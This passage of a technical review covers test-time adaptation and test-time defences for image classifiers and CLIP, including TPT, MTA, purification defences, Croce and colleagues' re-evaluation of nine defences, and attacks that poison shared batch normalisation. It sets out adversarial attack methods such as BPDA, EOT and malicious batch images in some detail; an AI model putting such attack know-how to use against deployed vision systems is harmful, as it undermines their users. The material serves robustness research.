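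### Test-time prompt tuning

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, brought this approach to CLIP. Their method, TPT, leaves both of CLIP's encoders alone and adjusts only the text prompt. The words "a photo of a" enter the text encoder as four vectors, and an optimiser can change these vectors freely, even if the result no longer corresponds to any words. For each test image, TPT does the following:

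1. Make 63 random crops of the image and enlarge each to full size. Together with the original, this gives 64 views.
2. Classify every view using the standard prompt, and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the tenth of the views with the lowest entropy, which is about six, and discard the rest. Shu and colleagues call this step confidence selection.
4. Average the predictions on the remaining views and compute the marginal entropy.
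5. Compute its gradient with respect to the four prompt vectors and take one step with AdamW, a common optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.005. On its first step AdamW uses little more than the sign of the gradient, so each number in the vectors moves by about 0.005.
6. Classify the original image using the tuned prompt, then restore the standard prompt for the next image.

TPT uses confidence selection because random crops often miss the object. A crop of a dog photograph may contain only grass, so its prediction has no bearing on the breed. For the smaller of the two CLIP models that Shu and colleagues tested, accuracy averaged over ImageNet and four variants was 44.2% without TPT, 45.9% with tuning on all 64 views, and 47.3% when confidence selection was added. Keeping a tenth of the views worked better than any other share they tried.

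They also compared tuning different parts of CLIP. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain and tuning the image encoder the smallest, which fits earlier findings that further training can distort an image encoder's features.

The four variants are standard tests of natural shift:

- **ImageNet-V2** has 10,000 ordinary photographs from a separate, later collection.
- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 of the ImageNet classes.
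- **ImageNet-Sketch** has 50,000 black-and-white sketches.
- **ImageNet-A** has 7,500 photographs that an ordinary network misclassifies.

Shu and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2022 for the larger of their two models, CLIP ViT-B/16:

| | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one prompt | 66.7% | 60.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 47.9% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.2% | 49.9% |
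| TPT | 69.0% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% |

TPT gained an average of 3.6 percentage points over the single prompt across the four variants, with nearly half of the total gain coming from ImageNet-A. The middle row gives the results of combining 80 hand-written prompts, such as "a sketch of a", which did slightly better than TPT on renditions and sketches. Anyone can prepare these prompts in advance, and they add almost no computation per image. On ten specialised datasets, including flowers, cars and satellite images, TPT raised the average from 63.6% to 65.1%, while the 80 prompts reached 64.6%.

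### When the method works

TPT works when CLIP's mistakes are mostly low-confidence and the confident views mostly agree on the right class. For example, CLIP might assign 55% to "dog" and 45% to "cat" for a photograph of a cat, because the animal is small and the background confusing. Some of the crops show the cat close up, and on these CLIP assigns 95% to "cat". Confidence selection keeps these crops, and the gradient step shifts the prompt in favour of "cat". A small shift is enough to correct the prediction, since the original probabilities were almost tied. If CLIP had assigned 98% to "dog" on the full photograph and on most crops, the same procedure would have raised that probability further. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that tuning on unlabelled test data can produce overconfident and incorrect outputs in this way.

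Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured how often a correct view of an image has lower entropy than an incorrect view of the same image. For CLIP ViT-B/16, this was true 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Under natural shift, confidence is therefore a useful guide to which views to trust.

Ranking views by entropy is much less useful on the images that the method still gets wrong. Sukumar and Thayasiyam studied cases in which the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one of the 64 views was right, which made up between 49% and 73% of all errors. To avoid selection bias, they used half of each image's views to identify these cases and the other half to measure the entropy ranking. The ranking fell to 50.3%, which is chance. Choosing views by entropy gave the right answer on 20.2% of these images, compared with 17.2% for choosing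 at random and 84.0% for an oracle that knew the labels and used the same views.

### Averaging in place of tuning

The gradient step is the most computationally demanding part of TPT because it backpropagates the loss through the text encoder for every image. Two papers from 2024 found this step unnecessary.

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models*, improved the image's feature vector and left the prompt unchanged. Their method, MTA, encodes the 64 views and searches for the point where their feature vectors are most densely clustered. Crops showing the object should produce similar features, while the features of crops showing grass or sky should be scattered. MTA builds on mean shift, an older algorithm that starts at a point and repeatedly moves to the weighted average of the nearby data until it stops at a peak of the density.

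The addition is a weight y_p for each view p, which Zanella and Ben Ayed call its inlierness score. Let f_p be the feature vector of the view, m the current estimate of the peak, and K a function that is large when its argument is close to zero. MTA starts m at the features of the original image and alternates two updates until they settle:

$$y_p \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda_y}\big[K(f_p-m) + \lambda\textstyle\sum_q w_{pq}\,y_q\big]\Big), \qquad m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_p y_p K(f_p-m)\,f_p}{\sum_p y_p K(f_p-m)}$$

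The number w_pq measures how similar CLIP's predictions on views p and q are, and the constants λ and λ_y are the same for all datasets. A view therefore gets a high weight if it lies near the peak, or if CLIP classifies it the same way as other views with high weights. Finally, MTA compares m with the class texts as if m were the features of an ordinary image.

MTA averaged 63.2% accuracy over ImageNet and the four variants, against 62.4% for TPT in the same comparison, and ran nearly three times as fast. On ImageNet-A it reached 57.4%. TPT was slightly ahead on the ten specialised datasets, with 64.8% against 64.6%. The weights are essential to MTA. Over all 15 datasets, mean shift with equal weights averaged 59.9%, which is worse than CLIP without augmented views (62.1%). Keeping only the most confident tenth of the views gave 63.3%, and using the inlierness scores gave 64.1%.

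*Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Zero. It uses the same 64 views and the same kind of confidence selection as TPT, then sets the softmax temperature τ to zero and averages the predictions. Each view's prediction then puts all its probability on the leading class, so averaging amounts to counting votes. Discarding the exact probabilities makes sense because cropping makes CLIP overconfident, as Sukumar and Thayasiyam report from the paper.

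The case against tuning rests on a property of marginal entropy. Sukumar and Thayasiyam credit Farina and colleagues with a proof that minimising it leaves the top class of the averaged prediction largely unchanged. With two classes, a and b, the reason is easy to see. Let z_{i,a} be the score of class a on view i before the softmax. Lowering the marginal entropy changes this score in proportion to

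$$-\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_{i,a}} = \frac1n\; p_{i,a}\,p_{i,b}\,\log\frac{\bar p_a}{\bar p_b}.$$

The sign depends only on which class leads the average. If class a leads, a small step along this gradient raises the score of a on every view, including views that favour class b, and widens a's lead. Exceptions are possible with many classes and a single prompt that affects all the scores together.

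TPT can still change the prediction for the original image, whose top class may differ from the one the selected views favour. But the change tends to be towards the class those views favour, and a defender can return that class directly. Zero does this, and Farina and colleagues report that it matches or exceeds the best earlier methods while running almost 10 times as fast as TPT and using a thirteenth of the memory.

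This is compatible with the result of Shu and colleagues, who found averaging inadequate but had averaged all the views, including the crops of grass. For the smaller CLIP model, their averaging without tuning gave 42.7% accuracy over the five ImageNet sets, compared with 44.2% for CLIP alone. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the effect of each step by changing one at a time on identical views. On ImageNet-A, selecting views by entropy raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points and the way of combining them added 2.1, while the gradient step changed it by −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the 18.9 points only recover accuracy lost to the random crops, since accuracy without selection was around 40%, well below that of CLIP on the unaltered images. They used their own reconstruction of the procedure, not the original code, and tested samples of 2,000 images per dataset, but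 their measurements agree with what MTA and Zero achieved without tuning.

### "Natural adversarial examples"

TPT and MTA both made their largest gains on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fooled classifiers of the time. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced the set, and its title is a misleading name for the images because nobody altered them. The paper's team downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through ResNet-50, a conventional network trained on ImageNet. They deleted every picture that the network classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class more than 15% probability. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) adds that a manual check then removed pictures with several objects.

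ImageNet-A resembles an attack on ResNet-50 because its photographs were selected so that ResNet-50 scores 0% on them. For any other network, it is a fixed set of difficult photographs. CLIP was not used to select them and labels 47.9% correctly without test-time adaptation, whereas an attacker tailors every perturbation to CLIP.

TPT's improvement from 47.9% to 54.8% on ImageNet-A measures accuracy under natural shift, not robust accuracy. The improvement depends on wrong predictions being uncertain and confident views being right. These conditions don't carry over to adversarial images, because an attacker can deliberately make CLIP confidently wrong. TPT and MTA therefore need separate tests under attack. Wang and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that adapting a network at test time could help to counter attacks, and noted in the same passage that attackers keep adapting to defences.

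## Test-time optimisation against attacks and its independent re-evaluation, 2020 to 2024

From 2020 on, researchers also used test-time optimisation to undo attacks. As with Tent, MEMO and TPT, the defender doesn't have the true label and must optimise something else, here a quantity that an attack disturbs.

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences in 2022 and sorted them into two designs. Input purification takes gradient steps on the pixels and passes the altered image to an unchanged network. Model adaptation changes the network's parameters, normalisation statistics or internal signals instead of the image. Seven of the nine purify the input.

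### Running the attack backwards

Purification is PGD in reverse. The attacker has moved the pixels to raise the cross-entropy loss, and the defender moves them again to lower an auxiliary loss L_aux that needs no label:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \gamma\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{aux}}(x^t)\big)$$

Here γ is the step size, and Π keeps the result within the defender's own budget ε_d around the image received.

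Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, tried several auxiliary losses. The most successful one on small photographs makes two views of the image agree:

$$L_{\text{aux}}(x) = \big\|f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x))\big\|_2^2$$

At test time, the loss compares the network's raw outputs, given by f, for two views of the image, one left unchanged by a_1 and one flipped and cropped by a_2. A perturbation fitted to one pixel grid tends to affect the two views differently, which raises the loss. The defence, SOAP, adjusts the image in five steps of 4/255 to lower it. Because the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, SOAP repeats this for a range of values of ε_d and keeps the smallest one that minimises the loss. Shi and colleagues found that the loss usually stopped falling just above the attacker's true budget.

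On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the small network had 0.15% accuracy under PGD without purification and 51.4% with it. Purified accuracy was slightly lower, at 51.0%, under the one-step fast gradient sign method, which is a warning sign because that attack is weaker than PGD.

This loss is zero when both views give the same wrong answer, a weakness it shares with marginal entropy. An attacker who knows about SOAP could search for such images. Shi and colleagues tested this with an attack that raises the classification loss while lowering L_aux, but it was less effective than the plain attack. They concluded that knowledge of the defence does not help the attacker.

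Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, used a contrastive loss, which also involves other images. A small extra network, trained on clean images, turns each view into a feature vector z. For two views i and j of the test image, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where the sum in the denominator includes views of other images. The loss is low when views of the test image resemble each other more than they resemble views of anything else. Mao and colleagues noticed that attacks on the classifier raise this loss too, although the attacker never aimed at it. Their defence takes 40 steps to bring it down again, within a budget of 2ε. They added it to networks that had already gone through adversarial training. For one of these on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.8% under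 the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 60.2% to 67.8% under AutoAttack.

They describe the attacker's position as "lose-lose". If the attacker ignores the defence, purification undoes part of the attack. If the attacker keeps the contrastive loss low, they have less of the budget left to fool the classifier. In their test, the most damaging attack gave the contrastive loss no weight, so they used defence-unaware attacks in the remaining experiments.

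The argument has a gap, because the attacker needs an image that the network misclassifies after purification, and that image may well start out with a high contrastive loss. To find one, the attacker has to raise the classification loss of the purified image, but the combined losses that Mao and Shi and their colleagues used measure classification before purification. Mao and colleagues also prove that restoring the contrastive signal raises an upper bound on accuracy, but this does not guarantee that accuracy itself rises.

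Two other purification methods need only the classifier's own outputs. Wu, Pan and colleagues proposed Hedge Defense in 2021. It changes the image to raise the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all K possible labels:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_d}\;\sum_{k=1}^K L\big(f(x+\delta),\,k\big)$$

According to Croce and colleagues, the idea is that wrongly classified images have stronger gradients, so these steps quickly reduce confidence in a wrong answer and hardly affect a right one. Anti-Adversary, which Alfarra, Perez and colleagues published in 2022, does nearly the opposite by changing the image in two steps to make the network more confident in the label it already predicts. Like lowering the entropy of a single prediction, this never changes the answer, apart from rare numerical errors, so any image that fools the static model also fools the defended one.

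### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues attacked these four defences and five others, all from 2021:

- **SODEF** adds a layer that solves a differential equation with stable end points, so that small disturbances should die out.
- **Closed-loop control** adds corrections to the network's internal signals, to bring them closer to the patterns that clean images produce.
- **ATLD+** and **AID-Purifier** change the image until a second network, trained to detect attacks, rates it as clean.
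- **ADP** adds noise to the image, removes it with a generative model and averages the predictions over ten such runs.

The attacker knows the defence and all its weights, but not the random numbers it will draw. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which is tested at ε = 2/255. The last column gives the time per image as a multiple of the static model's.

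| Defence | Originally reported | Re-measured | Static model alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-Adversary | 79.21% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Closed-loop control | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| SOAP | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
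| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

In the top five rows, the static model was already robust, and none of the defences improved on it. Four defences lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. The smallest drops are probably too small to prove harm, but they rule out the gains the original papers claimed.

In the bottom four rows, the static model had little or no robustness, so there was room to improve. ADP raised robustness from zero to 33.7%, but all five robust static models did better without a test-time defence and with a single pass per image. SOAP needs so much computation because it searches over budgets. With five steps, eleven values of ε_d and two views, it makes 110 forward and backward passes before it classifies the image.

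The re-measured values are also upper bounds. Croce and colleagues found one attack that reduced Anti-Adversary's accuracy to 63.7%, below the figure in the table.

### Where the higher figures came from

Some of the original tests ran AutoAttack on the static model and passed the resulting images to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or when the network already misclassifies the image. This is harmless in a test of the static model, but if that model withstands the attack on 60% of the images, at least 60% of the images passed to the defended model are unaltered.

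The results of Mao and colleagues show the effect. Their defence had 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.6% under PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack. Croce and colleagues obtained 67.0% when they repeated the AutoAttack test. When they instead gave the defence the most damaging perturbation found for each image, whether or not it had fooled the static model, accuracy was 63.9%. The same change reduced SODEF's accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%.

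A perturbation that fails to fool the network can still leave an image close to a decision boundary, and purification may then push it into the wrong class. A test of mostly clean images misses these errors. AutoAttack also does not increase the network's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one, so its successful images may lie only just over the boundary. A small disturbance can push such images back, as happened with DeepFool in the tests of random padding.

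Other overestimates came from the belief that attackers could not obtain a useful gradient. The researchers who proposed the closed-loop control defence argued that its optimisation was too hard to differentiate, and that an attacker would have to force its corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues replied that the defence can fail even when the corrections are not zero. They first repeated the original test, in which the attack ignored the defence, and measured 34.5% accuracy, compared with the published 50%. Then they let the defence compute its corrections, held these fixed and took the gradient of the final pass through the network. This version of BPDA ignores how the corrections depend on the image, but it reduced accuracy to 9.5%. A better variant of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

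They adjusted the approximation to each defence:

- **SOAP.** BPDA with the identity function would use only the gradient at the final purified image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over the intermediate images as well, which steers the whole path towards a wrong class. After 1,000 rounds, 3.7% accuracy remained.
- **Hedge Defense.** They attacked a cheaper version with 5 steps instead of 20, averaged over four random starts, and used the resulting images against the full defence.
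- **Mao and colleagues.** They combined BPDA with EOT, using 16 draws.
- **ADP.** The original test had approximated the purification with the identity function, although all of it is differentiable. Croce and colleagues computed gradients through the purification itself, leaving out only the calculation of its step size, and averaged them over 200 draws.
- **ATLD+.** Its single purification step is differentiable, so they let the gradient flow through it.

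Anti-Adversary makes the network highly confident almost everywhere, so the cross-entropy loss becomes flat and PGD gets no useful gradient. The high confidence also weakens attacks that use the predicted probabilities without gradients. RayS, which uses only the returned label, is unaffected, and accuracy under this attack was 66.6% for both the defended and the static model. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks and got 86.0% for both models, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's group set up the attacks incorrectly or stopped them too soon. Alfarra and colleagues had themselves noted that adversarial images made for the static model defeat the defence.

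AID-Purifier did help in one case outside the table, raising accuracy on photographed house numbers at ε = 12/255 from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack. The static model was unusually weak for an adversarially trained network, and Croce and colleagues got more than 40% from ordinary adversarial training.

### How to test such a defence

Croce and colleagues turned these cases into advice for later evaluations:

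1. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other networks, and include perturbations that failed to fool them.
2. Use attacks without gradients to check that the defended model really is more robust than the static one.
3. Attack the whole defence with a strong version of PGD, using several loss functions and restarts.
4. If the gradients vanish or don't exist, try several approximations, including ones that use the intermediate steps.
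5. If the defence is random, average over its draws or fix the random seed.
6. Write an attack for the particular defence, and expect it to do more damage than a defence-unaware one. If it does less, as in the tests of Mao and colleagues, the attack is probably faulty.

They also ask researchers to weigh any gain against the extra computation. Despite their results, they still consider test-time optimisation promising. Such a defence can respond to each image individually, and nine failures do not show that the idea can't work. They suggest that the extra computation could even become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use still more. That would deter an attacker with limited resources, though it would not raise robust accuracy as researchers usually define it.

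### Images that share a batch

The code released by Mao and colleagues took the comparison images for the contrastive loss from the same batch as the test image, so in an evaluation the attacker had altered those images too. Croce and colleagues wrote a version that kept the comparison images separate and hidden from the attacker. This version did not improve on the static model, even under transferred attacks.

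When the result for one image depends on the others in the batch, an attacker can exploit that dependence. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed this for Tent and five similar methods in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. An attacker who submits a few malicious images can make the network misclassify someone else's image in the same batch without changing that image.

The weak point is the normalisation, which uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. As a simplified example, take one channel of the network's internal signals, and let each of 200 images contribute a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An image with the value 0.5 keeps that value after normalisation. Now replace ten of the images with malicious ones whose value is 20. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 4.5, so the untouched image's value becomes

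$$\frac{0.5-1}{4.5}\approx -0.11.$$

Its sign has flipped, so the next layer receives a different signal. The attacker uses PGD on the malicious images to choose changes like this that produce a particular wrong label.

In their main tests, Wu and colleagues allowed the malicious images to have any valid pixel values. On ImageNet-C, ten malicious images in a batch of 200 caused the target image to receive a label chosen in advance in 98.7% of trials against Tent, and in at least 92.8% against each of the other methods. In the CIFAR-10 version of the test, ten images succeeded against Tent in only 23.2% of trials, and 40 succeeded in 83.9%. When the attack targeted all the untouched ImageNet-C images instead of one, 20 malicious images raised Tent's error rate on them from 45.5% to 75.0%.

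These tests make the strong assumption that the attacker knows the network's weights and can see the other images in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) objects that access to the current weights is often unrealistic, especially as they keep changing during adaptation. However, Wu and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method is in use, because the attack works through the normalisation alone. Mixing in the statistics from training and starting from an adversarially trained network both made the attack harder, but it could still succeed with more malicious images.

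*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) argues that earlier attacks are too conspicuous and proposes one that affects only images carrying a particular trigger.

Wu and colleagues note that adapting to one image at a time prevents one user's image from influencing another's result. MEMO and TPT work this way, starting afresh with every image. However, Wu and colleagues report that single-image methods usually perform worse than batch methods under natural shift. Single-image adaptation also does nothing against an attacker who alters the test image itself.

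### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) revived the idea of combining many views, but without test-time optimisation. The defence copies the image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, adds noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, and stacks the copies into one input. The network needs further training to accept this input, so the method changes more than a pure test-time defence does, but the training needs no attacked images.

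The defence also combines predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations and found that an attack on the final output leaves most earlier layers largely unaffected. For example, when an attack changes the final output from "dog" to "car", the classifiers on the middle layers still predict "dog".

A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores while limiting the influence of any one layer. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and takes the third-highest resulting score for each class. A smaller example uses three layers and takes the second-highest score instead. Suppose the layers score "dog" and "car" at (3, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 20), because an attacker has manipulated the last layer's scores. A plain average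 would give "car" 6.7 and "dog" 1.7. After the subtractions, the scores are (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). The second-highest score is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised models, at ε = 8/255. An ensemble of three such networks reached 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. With some adversarial training, it reached 78.1% and 51.3%, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the best published results they cite. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so their standard error is about four percentage points. As further evidence, they showed that attacks on their model produce changes people can interpret, such as features of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise.

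Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They rebuilt the last layer of the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found it only 60% of the time. They then trained single networks with the released code, since the larger models were not public, and attacked them on 100 test images:

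| Attack at ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Of the successive changes to PGD, removing CrossMax while computing the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 the most. CrossMax takes each class's score from a single layer, and that layer can change whenever the image changes, so the gradient is a poor guide to the next step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this switching as an obstacle for the attacker. It hinders the search for adversarial examples, but images made with a plain average in place of CrossMax still fool the full defence. Every technique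 in the table existed before 2024, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known methods thoroughly.

Zhang and colleagues' first version, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, reported accuracy near zero, but its attack had exceeded the perturbation budget. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to code that ran up to 20 rounds of PGD and measured each round's perturbation from the previous round's result instead of the original image. He measured changes of about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and the perturbation could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake, and the table above uses the corrected version. They now save the attacked images to disk and check them with a separate program.

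Fort maintains that the defence keeps some robustness. Using a stronger model than the one Zhang and colleagues first attacked, he measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under an adaptive attack that stayed within the perturbation budget. He calls this figure preliminary, and nobody else has confirmed it in the corrected evaluation. The two sides disagree about how much robustness remains, but neither result supports the original 48%.

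Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the model, seeing a road in the attacked image of a house and a mountain in the attacked image of the sea. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new answer is arguably right, but two images are too few to show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues inspected their own attacked images and found that some but not all of the perturbations resembled the new class.

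## Prompt tuning turned into a defence, 2024 to 2025

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) makes CLIP more accurate on difficult photographs, but on its own it gives almost no protection against attacks. In *R-TPT*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) attacked the ResNet-50 version of CLIP at ε = 1/255 on eight specialised datasets, including pets, cars and satellite images. Robust accuracy was 2.4% without TPT and 3.6% with it. At ε = 4/255, CLIP ViT-B/16 with TPT had a robust accuracy of 0.0% on seven of the eight datasets.

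Two features of the procedure explain most of this. First, TPT changes only the text prompt, and only by one small step, so the image's feature vector stays where the attack put it, usually far inside the region of a wrong class. Second, TPT makes its final prediction on the attacked image itself, although the perturbation may have lost much of its effect in the 63 random crops that are also available.

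Two defences were designed to fix entropy-based prompt tuning. TAPT (November 2024) starts from prompts trained on attacked images and can also adjust the input to the image encoder. R-TPT (2025) minimises a different entropy and bases its prediction on the augmented views.

### Prompts trained on attacked images

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TAPT*, begin with a training stage. CLIP's vision transformers cut an image into patches and process one vector per patch, and TAPT inserts a few extra vectors beside them. These form a visual prompt, which can change the image's features even though the encoder's weights stay fixed. The text prompt works as in TPT. Training follows a method known as adversarial prompt tuning, which looks for the prompt P that gives the lowest loss against the strongest perturbation:

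$$\min_P\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_P(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

This stage happens once and uses labelled ImageNet photographs. TAPT therefore needs some adversarial training, but no images or labels from the dataset it is later used on.

Wang and colleagues also record what CLIP's internal features normally look like. For every layer l of the image encoder, they store the mean and variance of the feature vectors on ImageNet, once with the adversarially trained prompt and once with a prompt trained in the ordinary way. TAPT then handles each test image as follows:

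1. Make 64 views and keep the most confident tenth, much as TPT does.
2. Compute the marginal entropy of the predictions on these views, and the mean m_l and variance v_l of their features at every layer.
3. Take one AdamW step on the prompts to lower the combined loss given below.
4. Classify with the tuned prompts, then restore the trained ones for the next image.

The loss adds two alignment terms to the marginal entropy:

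$$L_{\text{TAPT}} = H(\bar p) + \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}}$$

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j}\Big(\big|m_{l,j}-m^{\text{adv}}_{l,j}\big| + \big|v_{l,j}-v^{\text{adv}}_{l,j}\big|\Big)$$

L without a subscript is the number of layers, j runs over the entries of the feature vectors, and "adv" marks the statistics recorded with the adversarially trained prompt. L_clean has the same form but uses the statistics recorded with the ordinary prompt. An attack pushes the features away from their usual values, and these terms pull them back.

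Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5 and describe it as a balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Because the loss uses absolute differences, this value makes it flat between the clean and adversarial statistics, so it only acts on features that lie outside that range. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 in the clean statistics and 4 in the adversarial ones. If the test image gives 3, the alignment loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If it gives 2.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5, which is also 1. With any other α, the loss would pull the feature all the way to whichever stored value has the larger weight.

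### What the AutoAttack figures measure

Wang and colleagues tested TAPT on ImageNet and ten other datasets at ε = 1/255. They compared prompts in the image encoder only, shared prompts across both encoders, and separate prompts in each encoder. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, calculated by adding the reported gains to the accuracy of the trained prompts. Undefended CLIP scored 0.1%.

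| Place of the prompts | ViT-B/16, trained prompts only | ViT-B/16, TAPT | ViT-B/32, trained prompts only | ViT-B/32, TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 16.3% | 48.9% | 10.5% | 44.6% |
| Both, shared | 15.6% | 41.5% | 11.1% | 42.5% |
| Both, separate | 17.2% | 53.8% | 11.0% | 49.0% |

The largest gains, in the bottom row, are 36.6 and 38.0 percentage points. Clean accuracy was also higher than with the trained prompts. With ViT-B/16, TAPT correctly labelled 65.8% to 66.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, depending on where the prompts were, about as many as undefended CLIP.

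Entropy minimisation contributed more than alignment. The supplement to the conference version, *TAPT* (2025), reports robust accuracy on ImageNet of 21.2% with the trained prompts alone, 28.7% after adding alignment, 38.3% after adding entropy minimisation instead, and 48.2% with both. Entropy minimisation added 17 points on its own, whereas it barely helped TPT under attack. A likely reason is that TAPT starts from adversarially trained prompts. With these, CLIP already resists some attacks and its wrong predictions are probably less confident, which makes them easier for the optimiser to correct. The visual prompt may also help, because it lets the optimiser change the image's features.

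Resetting the prompts after each image also matters. When Wang and colleagues reset them only after every 32 images, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 51.6% on ImageNet but fell from 47.9% to 44.5% on the other ten datasets. Without any resets, accuracy collapsed to 0.5% on ImageNet and 3.8% on the others, much as MEMO's had when its changes accumulated. They recommend resetting after every image, partly because an attacker could otherwise use earlier images to corrupt the prompts for later ones.

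Wang and colleagues call their attacker white-box, but this describes access to CLIP rather than to the whole defence. The attacker uses gradients to alter the image before inference begins, and the loss it maximises does not include prompt tuning, so the attacks in the main tests do not adapt to it.

The results show signs of this. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD and did more damage to the trained prompts. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, ViT-B/16 with separate prompts had 65.3% accuracy under PGD and 57.1% under AutoAttack. With TAPT, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (80.3%) than under PGD (79.0%). The order also reversed with shared prompts. As in the test of Mao and colleagues' defence, AutoAttack's images may lie only just inside the wrong class, where a slight change of prompt can correct the prediction.

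The supplement adds two attacks meant to account for the defence. One uses random transformations to find perturbations that still work when the prompts change. Average accuracy under this attack was 50.1%, about the same as under PGD. The other optimises against both the alignment loss and CLIP's classification loss. It was more effective on all eleven datasets, reducing average accuracy to 46.3%. The largest drop was on satellite images, from 39.6% to 29.5%.

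*TAPT* presents this as a dilemma for attackers, who can either ignore the defence and fail or account for it and weaken their own attack. Mao and colleagues had made nearly the same argument for their purification method, and both versions have the same gap. Neither attack raises the image's classification loss after the prompts have changed, which determines whether TAPT fails. Because TAPT takes a single gradient step, an attacker could try to differentiate through it or approximate it with BPDA. The 46.3% is therefore an upper bound obtained with a partly adaptive attack.

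*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, attributes TAPT's remaining weakness to its use of one prompt for every kind of perturbation. It replaces that prompt with a bank of "expert" prompts and a small network that mixes them differently for each image. Two further loss terms keep the experts distinct and make the network use all of them. TAME reached 54.1% under AutoAttack with ViT-B/16 and 49.1% with ViT-B/32, hardly more than TAPT's 53.8% and 49.0% if the two tests are comparable. TAME's attacker also alters the image before inference.

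### Splitting marginal entropy in two

TAPT kept TPT's marginal entropy and added other terms. Sheng and colleagues thought marginal entropy was itself part of the problem, and their argument starts with an exact decomposition of it.

Let p_i be the prediction on view i and p̄ the average over n views. Writing the average out in front of the logarithm gives

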